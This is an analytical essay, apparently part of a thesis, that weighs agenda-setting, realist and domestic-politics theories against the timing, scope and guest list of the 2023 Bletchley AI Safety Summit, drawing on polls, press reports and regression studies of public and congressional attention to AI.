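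Baumgartner and colleagues acknowledge that "we cannot foresee the timing or the outcomes of the punctuations". They say predictions about individual policies may succeed in calm periods, but otherwise such "predictions" work only when the researcher already knows which campaigns succeeded, which makes them accommodations of a known result.

The theory doesn't narrow down what triggered the summit either. A large change can follow one event too big to ignore or the accumulation of many small ones. The theory could therefore explain the summit as a response to ChatGPT, but it could also have explained a summit that followed ten years of warnings without ChatGPT.

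It is also unclear whether Bletchley was a punctuation. It brought a large shift in attention, since a prime minister took up a subject that had belonged to specialists, but almost no change in law. Baumgartner and Jones's method works for budgets because the researcher picks the measure before looking at the results. Anyone picking a measure for Bletchley now already knows what happened, and can choose one that shows a punctuation or one that doesn't. The summit's suddenness would support the theory over a rival that predicted gradual adjustment by governments, but none of the other families of explanation predicted that.

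### Downs's five stages

In *Up and down with ecology*, Downs (1972) wrote about the American public's new interest in the environment, which had grown much faster than the environment had changed. He thought most major domestic problems went through the same five stages, at varying speeds.

In the *pre-problem stage*, a bad condition exists and may alarm some experts, but the public takes little notice. Conditions are usually worse at this stage than when the public becomes interested, as Downs thought was true of racism, poverty and malnutrition in the United States. In the next stage, *alarmed discovery and euphoric enthusiasm*, a dramatic series of events or something else makes people suddenly aware of the problem, and they feel confident that society can solve it fairly soon. Downs attributed this confidence partly to American optimism and to the pressure on American leaders to claim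 that every problem has a solution. He suspected that older cultures were more pessimistic.

The third stage is *realising the cost of significant progress*. People discover that solving the problem would take a great deal of money and require sacrifices from large groups. Smog, for example, comes partly from cars that millions of people like driving. At first people hope for a technical solution that would let everyone keep their benefits. Such solutions sometimes exist, but less often than people assume.

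A *gradual decline of intense public interest* follows, as some people become discouraged, others feel threatened and stop thinking about the problem, and the rest get bored. By then another issue is usually starting to cause alarm. In the *post-problem stage* the old issue gets less attention, with occasional revivals, but the institutions and programmes that governments created during the earlier alarm almost always survive, and average concern stays higher than it was before the public noticed the problem. The Office of Economic Opportunity, founded for the "War on Poverty", still existed when Downs was writing, although poverty was no longer a central public issue.

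*In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (Peters and Hogwood, 1985) tested part of this on US federal organisations and found that organisational activity peaked either when public concern was greatest or in the period immediately after. Critics have since complained that Downs proposed too many stages, ignored how one issue can raise or lower attention to another, and overlooked that new institutions can keep interest alive.

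### Whether AI risk fitted the cycle in 2023

Downs expected only some problems to follow this course. He listed three characteristics that these problems generally have to some degree, and AI risk in 2023 fit some of them better than others.

*A minority suffers much more than the majority.* Downs had in mind problems that affected millions of Americans but usually less than 15 per cent of the population, so most people had no personal experience to remind them of the problem. Some existing harms of AI, such as unfair automated decisions, fit this condition well. The risks central to Bletchley do not fit it, because hardly anyone in 2023 was suffering from an AI system that had escaped control, and the worst outcomes would affect everyone. A defender of Downs could reasonably say that his mechanism still applies, perhaps more strongly than in his own examples, because nobody has personal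 experience of a future danger. But this argument replaces the condition Downs stated with a different one.

*The arrangements that cause the suffering benefit a majority or a powerful minority.* This condition fits better. Millions of people enjoyed using chatbots, and AI companies and their investors expected large profits. Slowing the development of the most advanced models would have taken something away from both groups. Simonpoli (2023), in a student guide that applies the cycle to American racism, adds that the public can press for change more easily when it has a small group to blame, as it has the fossil-fuel industry for climate change. The leading AI laboratories could have been that group, but their heads were among the people raising the alarm.

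Downs's theory applies to problems that have no exciting qualities, or have lost them. He thought a problem had to be dramatic to hold attention, because much of the public follows the news as entertainment. AI was very exciting in 2023, so strictly the condition failed, and the theory did not yet imply that interest would fade. The condition would be met once the novelty had worn off. But AI companies keep releasing new models, and each release may renew the excitement, whereas poverty and traffic congestion seldom become exciting again. The condition also risks being circular, because the easiest way to tell whether an issue has stopped being exciting is to see whether people have stopped paying attention to it.

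Downs's sequence is also harder to apply to AI because the feared harm lies in the future. In his examples the condition was already bad, often at its worst, before the public noticed, whereas the people who feared advanced AI expected the danger to grow for years after the alarm. If they are right, a decline in public interest might not last, since accidents could bring the issue back in a way that Downs's phrase "spasmodic recurrences" hardly describes.

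### Competition for limited space

Hilgartner and Bosk (1988) explain the rise and fall of problems differently. They treat public attention as a scarce resource that problems compete for in places such as news organisations and legislatures. Each place has a limited "carrying capacity", because a newspaper has only so many pages and a parliament only so many hours. According to the website Big Think's summary of their paper, most conditions that somebody has labelled a problem never gain public attention. When a problem does succeed in one place, that encourages success in others, but limited space, competing problems and the need for continuing drama restrict its growth.

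This undermines the idea that an issue has a natural life course. Downs mentioned competition, but only as one of several reasons for a decline he thought would happen anyway. If Hilgartner and Bosk are right, how long an issue lasts depends on what else is happening. In the spring of 2023, AI was competing for attention in Britain with inflation, strikes and the war in Ukraine. A quiet month or a new crisis could have changed how much attention AI received, even if people's feelings about it had stayed the same.

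They also expect people to keep redefining the same problem, so attention can stay on AI while moving from extinction to jobs or copyright. A fall in articles about extinction would then be poor evidence that the public had lost interest in AI.

Their model is more realistic than Downs's but even less useful for prediction, because Downs at least says which stage comes next.

### What an observer could have derived for Bletchley

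None of these theories implied in 2022 that a surge of attention to AI was about to begin. Press coverage grew sharply after ChatGPT's release, and from then on Downs's theory was more useful on timing than Baumgartner and Jones's. If alarm puts pressure on leaders to show that they can solve a problem, and if governments are most active around the peak of concern, a British response was much more likely in 2023 than in 2025. For Baumgartner and Jones, the signs to look for were a disputed policy image and the arrival of new participants. Both had appeared by April 2023, with the pause letter and its signatories, so their theory would have justified raising the 5 per cent estimate, though it does not specify by how much. Even after an issue reaches the agenda, reforms often fail at the point of decision.

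Neither theory implied a summit, but a summit is consistent with both. It needs no legislation, so it meets little institutional friction and can follow a surge of attention almost as quickly as newspaper coverage does. It also lets a leader appear to be solving the problem while the alarm lasts, by bringing together the companies and the world's governments.

The attention theories do better on the summit's scope than Kingdon's theory, which made bias and automation the more likely subjects. Baumgartner and Jones argue that large changes come when newcomers with a different image of an issue push aside the specialists in charge, so an observer who knew that a large change was coming should have looked for its subject at the edge of the existing debate. Downs, like Hilgartner and Bosk, gives a reason to expect the most dramatic version of a problem to get the most attention. He also thought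 that people in the alarmed stage would hope for a technical remedy. Testing advanced models for dangerous capabilities looks like such a remedy, and it doesn't require people to give up chatbots.

These implications are real but imprecise. Mass unemployment, autonomous weapons and faked videos before an election are dramatic too, and a government can audit software for bias as easily as it can test whether the software helps with biological weapons. At most, the theories narrow the likely subjects to three or four, including catastrophic risk. Baumgartner and Jones would call the change in the government's own picture of AI risk during 2023 a new policy image, but it is easy to identify one afterwards.

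Downs's theory makes no prediction about *China*, since he wrote about the domestic problems of one country. Baumgartner and Jones's account of attention suggests that if leaders can keep only one view of AI in mind, the guest list should follow from that view. A government that sees AI mainly as a danger to everyone has a reason to invite China, and one that sees it mainly as a contest between powers has a reason not to. But both views had strong advocates in 2023, and the theory doesn't predict which would prevail in London, let alone explain why Beijing would accept.

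The two theories differ most on what should happen after the summit, but some of their predictions overlap. Both imply that institutions founded during a surge of attention will outlast it, and both allow for a drop in public interest, so neither the AI Safety Institute's survival nor such a drop can help us choose between them.

| After the surge | Punctuated equilibrium | Issue-attention cycle |
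|---|---|---|
| Public attention | Falls as specialists take the subject back | Falls as people tire of it or see what a solution would cost |
| New institutions | Survive | Survive |
| Control of the subject | Passes to a changed group of specialists that includes newcomers | No clear implication |
| Level of effort | Stays near its new level, with small yearly changes | Stays above the old level but well below what a solution would need |
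| Definition of the problem | Keeps its new form until the next disruption | Parts of it may become attached to a newer problem |

If the British government kept testing models for catastrophic risks long after newspapers had lost interest, with a steady budget and under the same description, that would fit Baumgartner and Jones. If it kept the institute but changed its purpose to address whatever worried voters next, that would fit Downs, or Hilgartner and Bosk. The summits that followed Bletchley provide another way to test these theories against each other.

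### Whether public attention to AI moves politicians

Downs's theory depends on a link between what the public notices and what politicians do. Schiff (2024), in *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers*, looked for one in American debate about AI from January 2017 to December 2019. He collected about 4.9 million public Twitter posts with the hashtag "#AI", 1,477 posts on AI by members of Congress and 5,773 *New York Times* articles. He used lists of keywords to identify three ways of presenting AI: as a source of innovation, an ethical and social problem, or a competition between countries. A post could belong to more than one.

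He first ran a regression on weekly totals for each pair of groups, correcting for the tendency of each week's figure to resemble earlier ones. The table shows the increase in congressional posts, relative to their usual weekly level, associated with a one-standard-deviation rise in attention from the public or the newspaper. The p-value is the probability of an association at least that strong if none existed.

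| Presentation of AI | Public and Congress | *New York Times* and Congress |
|---|---|---|
| All posts or articles on AI | 22.4% (p = 0.003) | 13.1% (p = 0.024) |
| Innovation | 20.2% (p = 0.015) | 18.0% (p = 0.012) |
| Ethics | 13.1% (p = 0.149) | 13.6% (p = 0.079) |
| Competition | 3.7% (p = 0.733) | 3.7% (p = 0.736) |

In the other direction, a similar rise in congressional posts was associated with an increase of only 2.4 per cent in posts by the public. This makes it less likely that Congress was leading the public.

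The second method, vector autoregression, models all three groups together and asks whether attention in one group predicts attention in another over the next two weeks:

yₜ = c + A₁yₜ₋₁ + A₂yₜ₋₂ + eₜ

Here yₜ is a list of the three groups' attention in week t, c is a constant, the matrices A₁ and A₂ show how much each group's attention depends on its own and the others' attention one and two weeks earlier, and eₜ is the variation the model doesn't explain. The results were similar. Public attention accounted for about 9 or 10 per cent of the variation in congressional attention to AI overall, and the public appeared to lead Congress on innovation but not on ethics or competition.

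Schiff concludes that the public has no special influence when it raises the ethical side of AI. His figures support a weaker conclusion, because the estimate for ethics is only somewhat smaller than the one for innovation, and with so few congressional posts a real effect could easily miss the usual threshold for significance. His descriptive figures show that between 2017 and 2019 the share of congressional posts on AI that touched on ethics rose from almost nothing to about half, while the public's share rose only from about 5 or 6 per cent to 8. Members of Congress therefore seem to have picked up their concern about AI from somewhere other than the public's posts.

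Schiff's study is limited as evidence about Britain. Its data end three years before ChatGPT, when far fewer people had used a chatbot or heard anyone predict human extinction. People who post with the hashtag "#AI" are not a representative sample of the public, and the effect of 22.4 per cent amounts to about one and a half extra posts a week from the whole of Congress. Posting also takes a politician almost no effort compared with a summit, which takes up months of a government's time. Schiff warns against reading the results as causal, because some outside event could have moved both groups. He also cites research by Pablo Barberá and colleagues on 100 policy topics, which found that the general public did not lead Congress's priorities. Even so, his results count slightly against the idea that public fear of AI pushed Sunak into holding a summit, because the link was strongest for innovation,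 a hopeful subject.

Swedish evidence points to a different source of influence. Researchers closely read opinion pieces from several leading newspapers, published from the early 2010s until after the release of ChatGPT, to see who was writing about AI and how. Their preliminary findings were that academics were steering the debate while party politicians stayed relatively quiet, and that the discussion had become more substantive and more concerned with risk in recent years. Opinion pages favour people who write for a living, so this method probably overstates the role of academics, and it cannot show that anyone in government was persuaded. But the pattern resembles Britain's in the spring of 2023, when researchers and company heads signed the public warnings. The difference is that in Britain the prime minister, Sunak, responded by taking up the subject himself within weeks.

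If specialists and company heads led the way in Britain too, that weakens Downs's theory more than Baumgartner and Jones's. In Downs's account, public alarm puts pressure on leaders. Baumgartner and Jones need only newcomers with a new image of the subject and a leader who turns to it, whether or not many voters have. The order of events could help to separate the two theories. If polls, press coverage and parliamentary questions rose well before Downing Street took an interest, that would support Downs. If the prime minister became interested after private meetings, while most voters still thought of AI as a clever toy, Downs's theory would explain little of what happened in June 2023.

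## Realism: power, rivalry and Britain's standing

Alarm may lead a prime minister to take up an issue, but a summit also needs foreign governments to attend. The two governments whose attendance mattered most in 2023, the United States and China, were rivals in AI, and realist theories start from this kind of rivalry.

Mearsheimer's *The False Promise of International Institutions* (1994) bases realism on five assumptions. No authority stands above states, a condition realists call *anarchy*. Every state has some capacity to hurt others, and none can be certain what the others intend. States want above all to survive, and they think strategically about how to do so. Mearsheimer argues that these assumptions together lead states to fear each other, rely on themselves and seek more power than their rivals. Some realists instead think that states mainly want to preserve the existing balance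 of power.

### Gains, terms and standing

Realists accept that states cooperate. Germany and the Soviet Union combined against Poland in 1939, and the Cold War superpowers signed arms control agreements. But Mearsheimer thinks states limit their cooperation because they worry that the other side will cheat or gain more. Grieco (1988), in *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation*, argued against liberal institutionalists, who hold that international institutions can help self-interested states cooperate. He thought they had misunderstood how anarchy makes states unwilling to do so. In a later passage, quoted in the Open University's *China and the USA* course, he called states "acutely sensitive to any erosion of their relative capabilities".

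A short formula expresses this concern for relative gains:

U = V − k(W − V)

Here U is the value a state places on a deal, V is its own gain, W is the other side's gain, and k is how much it minds a gap between the two. Suppose a deal brings one state a gain of 2 and its rival a gain of 5. If the first state hardly minds the gap (k = 0.2), it values the deal at 1.4 and signs. If it minds a lot (k = 1), it values the deal at −1 and refuses, even though signing would leave it better off. When both sides gain equally, k makes no difference.

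Mearsheimer argues against the belief that institutions keep the peace. He defines an institution as a set of rules on how states should cooperate and compete, and argues that the most powerful states write those rules to keep or increase their share of power. He sees NATO, for example, as an American tool for managing the Soviet threat, and thinks the balance between the two blocs did more for stability than the alliance itself. If formal institutions constrain states this little, a declaration without enforceable rules should constrain them even less. Game theorists use the term *cheap talk* for messages that require no sacrifice to send and bind nobody. On a cheap-talk version of realism, any government may sign such a declaration, whatever it thinks of the other signatories.

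Stephen Krasner's *Global Communications and National Power* (1991) examines cases where states want an agreement but disagree about its terms. An outcome lies on the *Pareto frontier* if no state can do better without another doing worse. Many scholars of cooperation study how states can reach this frontier, whereas Krasner studies which point on it they choose. He argues that the choice depends mostly on bargaining power.

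Suppose Britain and the United States would each get a payoff of 1 from separate approaches to AI safety. A common approach on American terms would give the United States 3 and Britain 2, and one on British terms would reverse those payoffs. Both would have a reason to agree. But if the United States could get 2.5 by acting alone, it would refuse the British terms, and Britain would still accept the American ones because 2 is better than 1.

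Krasner found that states created no international regime where they disagreed on basic principles and power was very unequal, as in radio broadcasting and satellite observation of the earth. In those areas, the stronger states did as they pleased. Sharing out the radio spectrum caused little conflict before the 1970s because every state wanted to avoid interference. Disputes began when new technologies changed what states wanted and what they could do.

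Another version of the realist explanation concerns status. A middle power cannot compel larger states to adopt its rules, but it can gain some influence over what they discuss by hosting them. In *AI Safety Summit: Can Britain write the AI rulebook?*, an article for Chatham House's magazine, Olivia O'Sullivan (2023) urged Britain to use the summit to take on a "problem-solving role" in AI governance. The status explanation differs from Mearsheimer's realism, since Britain's survival hardly depended on hosting the summit. It is closer to the older realism of Hans Morgenthau, who thought that states have a will to power and do not merely seek security.

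### What an observer could have expected

The four versions lead to different expectations about the three facts.

| Version | Timing | Scope | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative gains | No summit, or one before rivalry over AI grew sharper | Dangers that threaten all sides about equally | Excluded, or unwilling to come |
| Cheap talk | No particular year | Anything, in general terms | Free to come and sign |
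| Bargaining over terms | Soon after a technology changes what states want | Whatever the strongest state prefers | Present if the strongest state accepts it |
| Status-seeking | Before larger powers settle the rules | A subject on which nobody else has taken the lead | Welcome, because it makes the event look global |

Concern for relative gains does not explain the summit's *timing*, because the restrictions the United States placed on chip sales to China in October 2022 should have made a meeting of both powers less likely in 2023 than in 2019. Status-seeking does not explain it either, since Britain was already a middle power in 2019 but did not hold the summit that the Lords committee had proposed. Krasner's argument about new technology explains the timing better. Someone who read it in early 2023 would have expected several governments to start promoting their own terms for AI, and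 Britain, the United States, the EU and the G7 were all doing so within the year. It also explains why Britain would hurry, because a host with little bargaining power has most to gain before other governments have made up their minds. But this explanation depends on the arrival of ChatGPT or something like it, which no balance-of-power theory would have predicted.

The relative-gains version supports two opposite conclusions about the summit's *scope*, and realists have no rule for deciding which is stronger. A terrorist with an AI-designed pathogen would threaten the United States and China alike, so if rivals meet at all, they should discuss dangers like that one. But the most advanced models also matter most for national power, so governments should be reluctant to discuss them with a rival and should prefer a safer subject, such as bias in hiring software.

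The relative-gains and cheap-talk arguments conflict most clearly over China. On the first, Washington should want China kept away, because a meeting at which American and British developers explain how they test their models might help Chinese developers catch up. Beijing should be wary too, because limits on frontier models might preserve an American lead. On the cheap-talk argument, V and W are both zero, so U is zero for any k, and a small side benefit, such as appearing responsible, is enough to make signing worthwhile. Realists could have explained a Chinese absence by relative gains, and they can explain China's signature by saying that the text was empty. Because they can choose between these explanations after the event, their theory made no prediction about China.

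A realist can avoid the problem by predicting in advance which agreements rivals will join, based on what each involves. Realism would then predict that rivals sign general statements but avoid cooperation that would transfer capabilities or sensitive information. This fits Bletchley, where China endorsed the Declaration but had no part in the agreement on testing. A lack of expertise cannot easily explain its absence from that agreement, because China had advanced developers, two of which attended the summit. China did back the scientific report, but the report summarised existing research and so revealed few secrets.

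The repaired version therefore explains the limits of China's participation better than Kingdon's theory or the attention theories do. It explains China's invitation less well, because in the summer of 2023 nobody could be sure what commitments the summit would produce.

### Britain's weight beside America's and China's

Britain had far fewer AI resources than the United States or China. Bloomberg's *Rishi Sunak Finds US Reluctant to Give Ground on AI Safety* (2023), citing Stanford University's AI Index, reported that the British AI industry attracted $4.4 billion of investment in 2022, less than a third of China's total and less than a tenth of America's. Those ratios imply more than $13 billion for China and more than $44 billion for the United States, so Britain's share of the three countries' combined total was about 7 per cent at most. Sunak liked to describe Britain as the third AI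 power, and the figures are consistent with a distant third place.

Investment is only a rough measure of power. Britain was also home to Google DeepMind, and OpenAI had chosen London for its first office abroad. CSIS's *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 2* observed that Britain and the United States together hosted the vast majority of leading laboratories. But DeepMind belonged to an American company, and the new British institute would depend on American firms for most of the models it wanted to test. Besides unequal gains, realists worry about this kind of dependence, because a state that relies on another for something essential is open to pressure.

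Sunak sought President Biden's backing for the summit on a visit to Washington in June, and Bloomberg took this as a sign that Britain was the junior partner. If Krasner's argument is right, we would expect a weaker ally to make such a request. However, any prime minister who wanted the American laboratories and a senior American delegation at his summit would have spoken to the president first, whether his motive was fear of the technology, national prestige or votes. The request is therefore better evidence of Britain's dependence than of Sunak's motive for holding a summit.

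Nor did American support bring the president himself. Giorgia Meloni of Italy was the only other leader of a G7 country to attend.

### Washington in the week of the summit

On 26 October, Sunak announced what he called the world's first AI safety institute. The same day, the White House's *Statement by Press Secretary Kirsten Allen on the Vice President's and Second Gentleman's Travel to the United Kingdom* (2023) presented Kamala Harris's trip as a way to advance the administration's "global leadership" on AI. On 30 October, Biden signed his executive order on AI, and the G7, under Japan's leadership, published guiding principles and a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI.

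On 1 November, the first day of the summit, Harris gave her main speech at the American embassy in London. Bloomberg reported that she spoke there rather than at Bletchley to get more press attention. In the White House's *Remarks by Vice President Harris on the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), she accepted that AI-enabled cyberattacks and bioweapons could threaten humanity, but suggested that losing his health cover because of a faulty algorithm was also "existential" for an old man. She wanted AI safety to cover the "full spectrum" of risk. She announced an American AI Safety Institute and said the administration intended its domestic policies to be a model for global policy. She also announced that 30 countries had joined an American commitment on the responsible military use of AI, which Washington was pursuing separately from Sunak's summit.

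Gina Raimondo, the commerce secretary, announced the same institute at Bletchley that day. Bloomberg quoted her as saying that countries had to work together on global problems but "we will compete as nations". The US Department of Commerce's prepared text, *Remarks by Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo at the AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023), has the milder "Even as nations compete vigorously, we can and must search for global solutions". She may have changed the line as she spoke. Both versions mention competition while arguing for cooperation, and the prepared text goes on to recall that the superpowers cooperated in the nuclear age. The remark is weak evidence of rivalry with Britain, particularly since the obvious competitor was China.

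Anand Menon, who directs the think tank UK in a Changing Europe, told Bloomberg that the United States "definitely cut across the summit" and called the timing of its announcements insensitive. A British official replied that Washington had told London about its planned institute months earlier, and that both governments had intended the announcement to coincide with the summit. An American official said the two governments had worked together very closely. Sunak welcomed the American institute and said such cooperation was what he had wanted from the summit.

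Both officials had good reason to deny a quarrel and would probably have done so even if there had been one. But other facts support them. Raimondo promised a formal partnership between the two institutes, as Sandle and Holton reported for Reuters that day, and the governments signed one the following April, according to Insurance Journal (2024). CSIS also thought the institutes would complement each other, with the American one turning an existing risk framework into technical guidance for federal agencies and the British one concentrating on research. Harris praised Sunak's "great leadership" on 2 November, according to the American Presidency Project's *Remarks by the Vice President in an Exchange with Reporters in Bletchley* (2023), though as a guest she was unlikely to say anything else.

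Krasner's theory can apply even to close allies, since each may still try to make its own approach the common one, and Harris was open about wanting this for the American approach. But American officials did not press one consistent alternative to the British agenda. While Harris was widening the meaning of AI safety in London, Raimondo's prepared speech at Bletchley described the summit's purpose as addressing "the unique dangers of the most advanced AI", from misuse and from systems that do not operate as intended. Her description matched the British scope almost exactly. It is therefore hard to say which American preference determined the agenda, if the strongest state's preference did.

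Cuéllar (2023), in *The UK AI Safety Summit Opened a New Chapter in AI Diplomacy*, saw the same week as a British success. He thought the summit had spurred other governments to act faster, and counted the executive order and the G7 code among the results. His institution, the Carnegie Endowment, had advised Britain on the summit, and his article includes China in the testing commitment although the British government's list does not. His reading is still possible, because the White House would have published before 1 November whether it wanted to upstage Sunak or was working to his deadline.

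The content of the executive order is better evidence about power than its date. However friendly the two governments were, Washington could compel the leading companies to report under the order, while London had to rely on voluntary promises of access.

### What power does not explain

Realism easily explains the lack of binding rules. States that fear cheating and unequal gains will not accept limits on an important technology when nobody can check that others are complying. According to Cuéllar, the leaders in the final closed session at Bletchley did discuss how to "trust but verify" that countries keep their agreements. A realist in 2022 would have confidently and correctly predicted a voluntary outcome.

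Realism deserves only modest credit for this forecast, because Kingdon's theory and the attention theories also predict measures that cost little and meet little resistance. The G7 makes the realist explanation look even less necessary. Its code of conduct was also voluntary, although its members are close allies and do not include China. If fear of rivals kept Bletchley from producing binding commitments, a group of allies should have gone further. A realist can answer that allies also fear each other, as Mearsheimer says of British and French reactions to German reunification. But then the theory predicts weak agreements among any group of states, and the EU was about to adopt binding AI rules for all its members.

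Britain's own position has a simpler explanation. Sunak said governments should not "rush to regulate" AI, and his AI minister told Bloomberg that Britain planned no AI legislation in the next session of Parliament. A government unwilling to bind companies at home was unlikely to propose an international treaty that would require it to do so.

Realism has much more trouble explaining why there was a summit at all. If declarations change nothing, it is odd that 28 governments sent delegations to negotiate one and that the host spent months preparing it. Mearsheimer's claim that institutions matter only on the margins implies that a meeting will achieve little, but it does not explain why anyone would call one. Ruggie (1995), replying to Mearsheimer, pointed out that American policymakers after the Second World War had institutional aims as well as an interest in the balance of power, as their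 support for the United Nations and European unification showed. Some of those who came to Bletchley had similar aims. South Korea's science minister, for instance, called in his speech for an international AI organisation under the United Nations. This does not prove that institutions restrain states, but it suggests that some governments want them for reasons other than immediate advantage.

The main versions of realism also struggle to explain why Britain was the host. If powerful states create and shape institutions, the United States should have called the first summit on AI safety. The status-seeking version exists largely to explain such cases, and it has some support beyond Britain, because middle powers do seem to have competed to convene talks on AI. Japan led the G7's work, and South Korea and France agreed to host the next two summits. France had its own reasons for ambition,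 including the start-up Mistral AI, which had raised $113 million within a month of its founding.

This makes a middle-power host fairly likely, but it does not single out Britain. Britain had advantages in its laboratories and its closeness to Washington, and having left the EU, it could not shape the bloc's AI rules from inside. But its closeness to Washington could also count against it. CSIS doubted that Britain could differ enough from the United States to act as an independent arbiter, and a neutral host for Washington and Beijing would ideally be less attached to one of them. Canada, Japan and France were also plausible hosts. An observer in 2022 might reasonably have ranked Britain near the top of the possible hosts, but not so far ahead that its selection strongly confirms the theory.

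Realists usually treat the state as a single actor with lasting interests. Britain's interest in its standing among larger powers predated Sunak and would have been much the same under Liz Truss or a Labour prime minister. If status for Britain was the main motive, officials should have been looking for a way to gain it through AI before Sunak took office, and his successor should have valued the role too. If the idea came from Sunak and his advisers and interested few others in government, the summit may have been meant mostly to raise his own standing.

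## Domestic politics: what the summit offered Rishi Sunak

A prime minister can gain from a summit even if his country gains very little. According to accounts based on domestic politics, leaders choose foreign initiatives largely for what they themselves gain at home, which may be votes, an advantage over opponents in their own government, or a reputation that outlasts their time in office.

The best-known theory of this kind is the *two-level game*, which the American political scientist Robert Putnam described in *Diplomacy and domestic politics* (1988). In Putnam's account, a leader plays at two tables at once. Foreign leaders sit at the first, and party figures, government departments, interest groups and the leader's own political advisers sit at the second. A move that makes sense at one table may be disastrous at the other, and a leader who fails to satisfy the domestic table may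 lose office.

### Bargaining at two tables

Putnam's main example is the Bonn summit of 1978. West Germany agreed to a fiscal stimulus worth 1 per cent of its national product, the United States to lift price controls on domestic oil by the end of 1980, and Japan to make new efforts towards 7 per cent growth. In each government, a powerful minority already favoured the policy that other countries wanted but could not get it adopted. Helmut Schmidt, the German chancellor, posed as reluctant while privately welcoming the pressure. Putnam thought the leaders would very probably not have made these changes without the summit, but that foreign pressure would have failed without any domestic support.

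Putnam divided such bargaining into two stages. Negotiators reach a tentative agreement, and then each side decides at home whether to ratify it. Ratification may mean a vote in a legislature, but he also counted informal consent by departments, interest groups or the public. A country's *win-set* is the set of agreements that would gain enough support at home if people could only accept or reject them as they stood. Governments can make a deal only where their win-sets overlap.

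Suppose that possible agreements on AI run from 0, a statement of concern, to 10, binding limits on training new models, and that Britain would ratify anything up to 4, the United States anything up to 3 and China anything up to 2. Their win-sets, the ranges of agreements each would ratify, overlap between 0 and 2, so all three governments can sign a weak declaration. If voters in a fourth country rejected anything below 5 as a sham, no text could satisfy all four. A small win-set can also help a negotiator. Here, China can hold the agreement down to 2, although Britain and the United States would both accept 3.

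The Bletchley Declaration was close to 0 on this scale. The government also planned no AI legislation for the coming session, so companies faced no new legal duties, and no department had to surrender powers or take a contested bill through Parliament. Hardly anyone at home stood to lose, which made the summit politically easy for Sunak. The need for ratification, the most distinctive part of Putnam's theory, can therefore explain little about the outcome, because it required so little domestic consent.

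The government did face some pressure to legislate. Ritchie and colleagues recount that in the spring of 2023 the Conservative MP Damian Collins wanted to make companies demonstrate that their systems were safe, and that the Liberal Democrat peer Lord Clement-Jones thought the white paper amounted to "toothless exhortation". A summit let Sunak answer such critics without a bill, which could explain why a government opposed to early regulation wanted to lead the world on safety. But the critics were too few to threaten him, and ministers could probably have gone on disagreeing with them without much political damage.

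Putnam's account of leaders' own motives is more useful for Bletchley. A leader may hope that an agreement, or its results, will make him more popular. He may use foreign negotiations to get a policy he already wants past opponents at home, as Schmidt did. Or he may be pursuing his own idea of the national interest, which Putnam thought the best explanation of Woodrow Wilson's commitment to the Versailles Treaty. This last motive would cover a prime minister who sincerely feared advanced AI, so the two-level game is compatible with almost any reason for holding a summit. But Putnam also presumed that a leader who has to choose will normally put his domestic position first, because he often needs it to stay in office, and a given case could contradict that presumption.

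Putnam also observed that appearing on the world stage usually gives a head of government an advantage over the opposition, partly because of the media attention. He called such gains "transaction benefits", and thought that Western summits had come to emphasise publicity over substance so that leaders could get these benefits without making burdensome agreements. He published this 35 years before Bletchley, and it describes that summit fairly well. But it would describe a summit on ocean plastic or pandemics equally well, so it doesn't explain why the summit was about AI.

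### A prime minister behind in the polls

Sunak became prime minister in October 2022, after Liz Truss's 49 days in office. Labour led by 16 to 32 points in polls taken in his first few days. By the first weeks of April 2023 the lead had narrowed to between 11 and 18 points in most polls, but Sunak's recovery did not last. The British magazine Prospect reported that his net rating fell from −10 in late April and early May to −20 by late June with the pollster Deltapoll, and from −6 to −14 with Redfield & Wilton.

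Labour led the Conservatives by 47 per cent to 25 in Ipsos' *Eight in ten Britons are dissatisfied with how the government is running* (2023), a survey of 1,033 adults that began a week after Sunak announced the summit. In the same survey, 28 per cent were satisfied with Sunak and 59 per cent were dissatisfied. Labour's lead had grown from 16 points to 22 since May, though a change of that size is within sampling error. Ipsos pointed to inflation, interest rates and the return of the scandal over lockdown parties in Downing Street. In September the lead was still 20 points, according to *Britain needs a fresh team of leaders* (2023) on the news site London Loves Business.

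Sunak also had to face an election by January 2025. Parliament had first met in December 2019 and would dissolve automatically after five years, with polling day no more than 25 working days later.

The economy was weak. The Office for Budget Responsibility, the official forecaster, cited limited productivity growth, stagnant business investment and persistently high inflation, and 58 per cent of those in the June survey expected things to get worse over the next year. Sunak looked to technology for growth. In the spring of 2023 his government gave £100 million to a new taskforce on foundation models, the large general-purpose systems behind products such as ChatGPT, as part of its effort to make Britain a "science and technology superpower" by 2030. Ritchie and colleagues say the taskforce was originally meant to secure national capability and encourage the adoption of safe and reliable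 models. In June the government shifted the taskforce's focus towards safety, and the taskforce later became the AI Safety Institute.

An observer in January 2023 could have known nearly all of this, including Sunak's interest in technology and his connections in Silicon Valley, and could reasonably have predicted a prominent technology policy before the election. But the white paper and the taskforce, both mainly about growth, had fulfilled that prediction by the spring. A global meeting about the dangers of AI was a much less obvious next step for a prime minister in his position.

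Few voters were asking for an AI summit. In Ipsos' *Issues Index October 2023* (2023), a survey of 1,017 adults about the important issues facing Britain, 38 per cent named the economy, 35 per cent inflation, 31 per cent the health service and 22 per cent immigration. AI was not among the nine most common answers, the last of which was education at 14 per cent. The Office for National Statistics (2023) found much higher figures in late October, including 89 per cent for the cost of living and 84 per cent for the health service, but AI was not among its top five issues either.

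Ipsos began interviews for its *Issues Index November 2023* (2023) six days after the summit ended. Its summary, *The economy remains the most mentioned important issue facing Britain* (2023), reported that the five leading issues had not changed. London Loves Business noted that mentions of defence and foreign affairs rose from 5 to 11 per cent. The war that began in Israel and Gaza in October is a likelier cause of that rise than the summit.

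### Whether the summit could win votes

These surveys measure what people thought important, but a leader can gain from looking competent on a subject that few voters would raise themselves. The electoral explanation is therefore worth testing against the summit's timing, scope and guest list.

The domestic-politics theory explains the summit's *timing* moderately well. A prime minister who wanted votes would hold his summit before the last possible polling day, in January 2025, which all but rules out a summit in 2025. But the theory does not favour 2023 over 2024. Holding the summit nearly fifteen months before that deadline gave voters plenty of time to forget it, though Sunak could choose an earlier election and called one for July 2024.

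The electoral explanation predicts that the summit's *scope* would cover a popular subject. AI offered several, such as online fraud, children's safety, jobs, and shorter waits for hospital treatment. Sunak mentioned fraud and child sexual abuse among the risks of AI in his speech on 26 October, according to *Rishi Sunak's AI summit is a bold gamble* (Gill, 2023), written for the Institute for Government, a London think tank. Yet the government built the summit around biological attacks, cyber-attacks and loss of control, dangers that most voters had never encountered.

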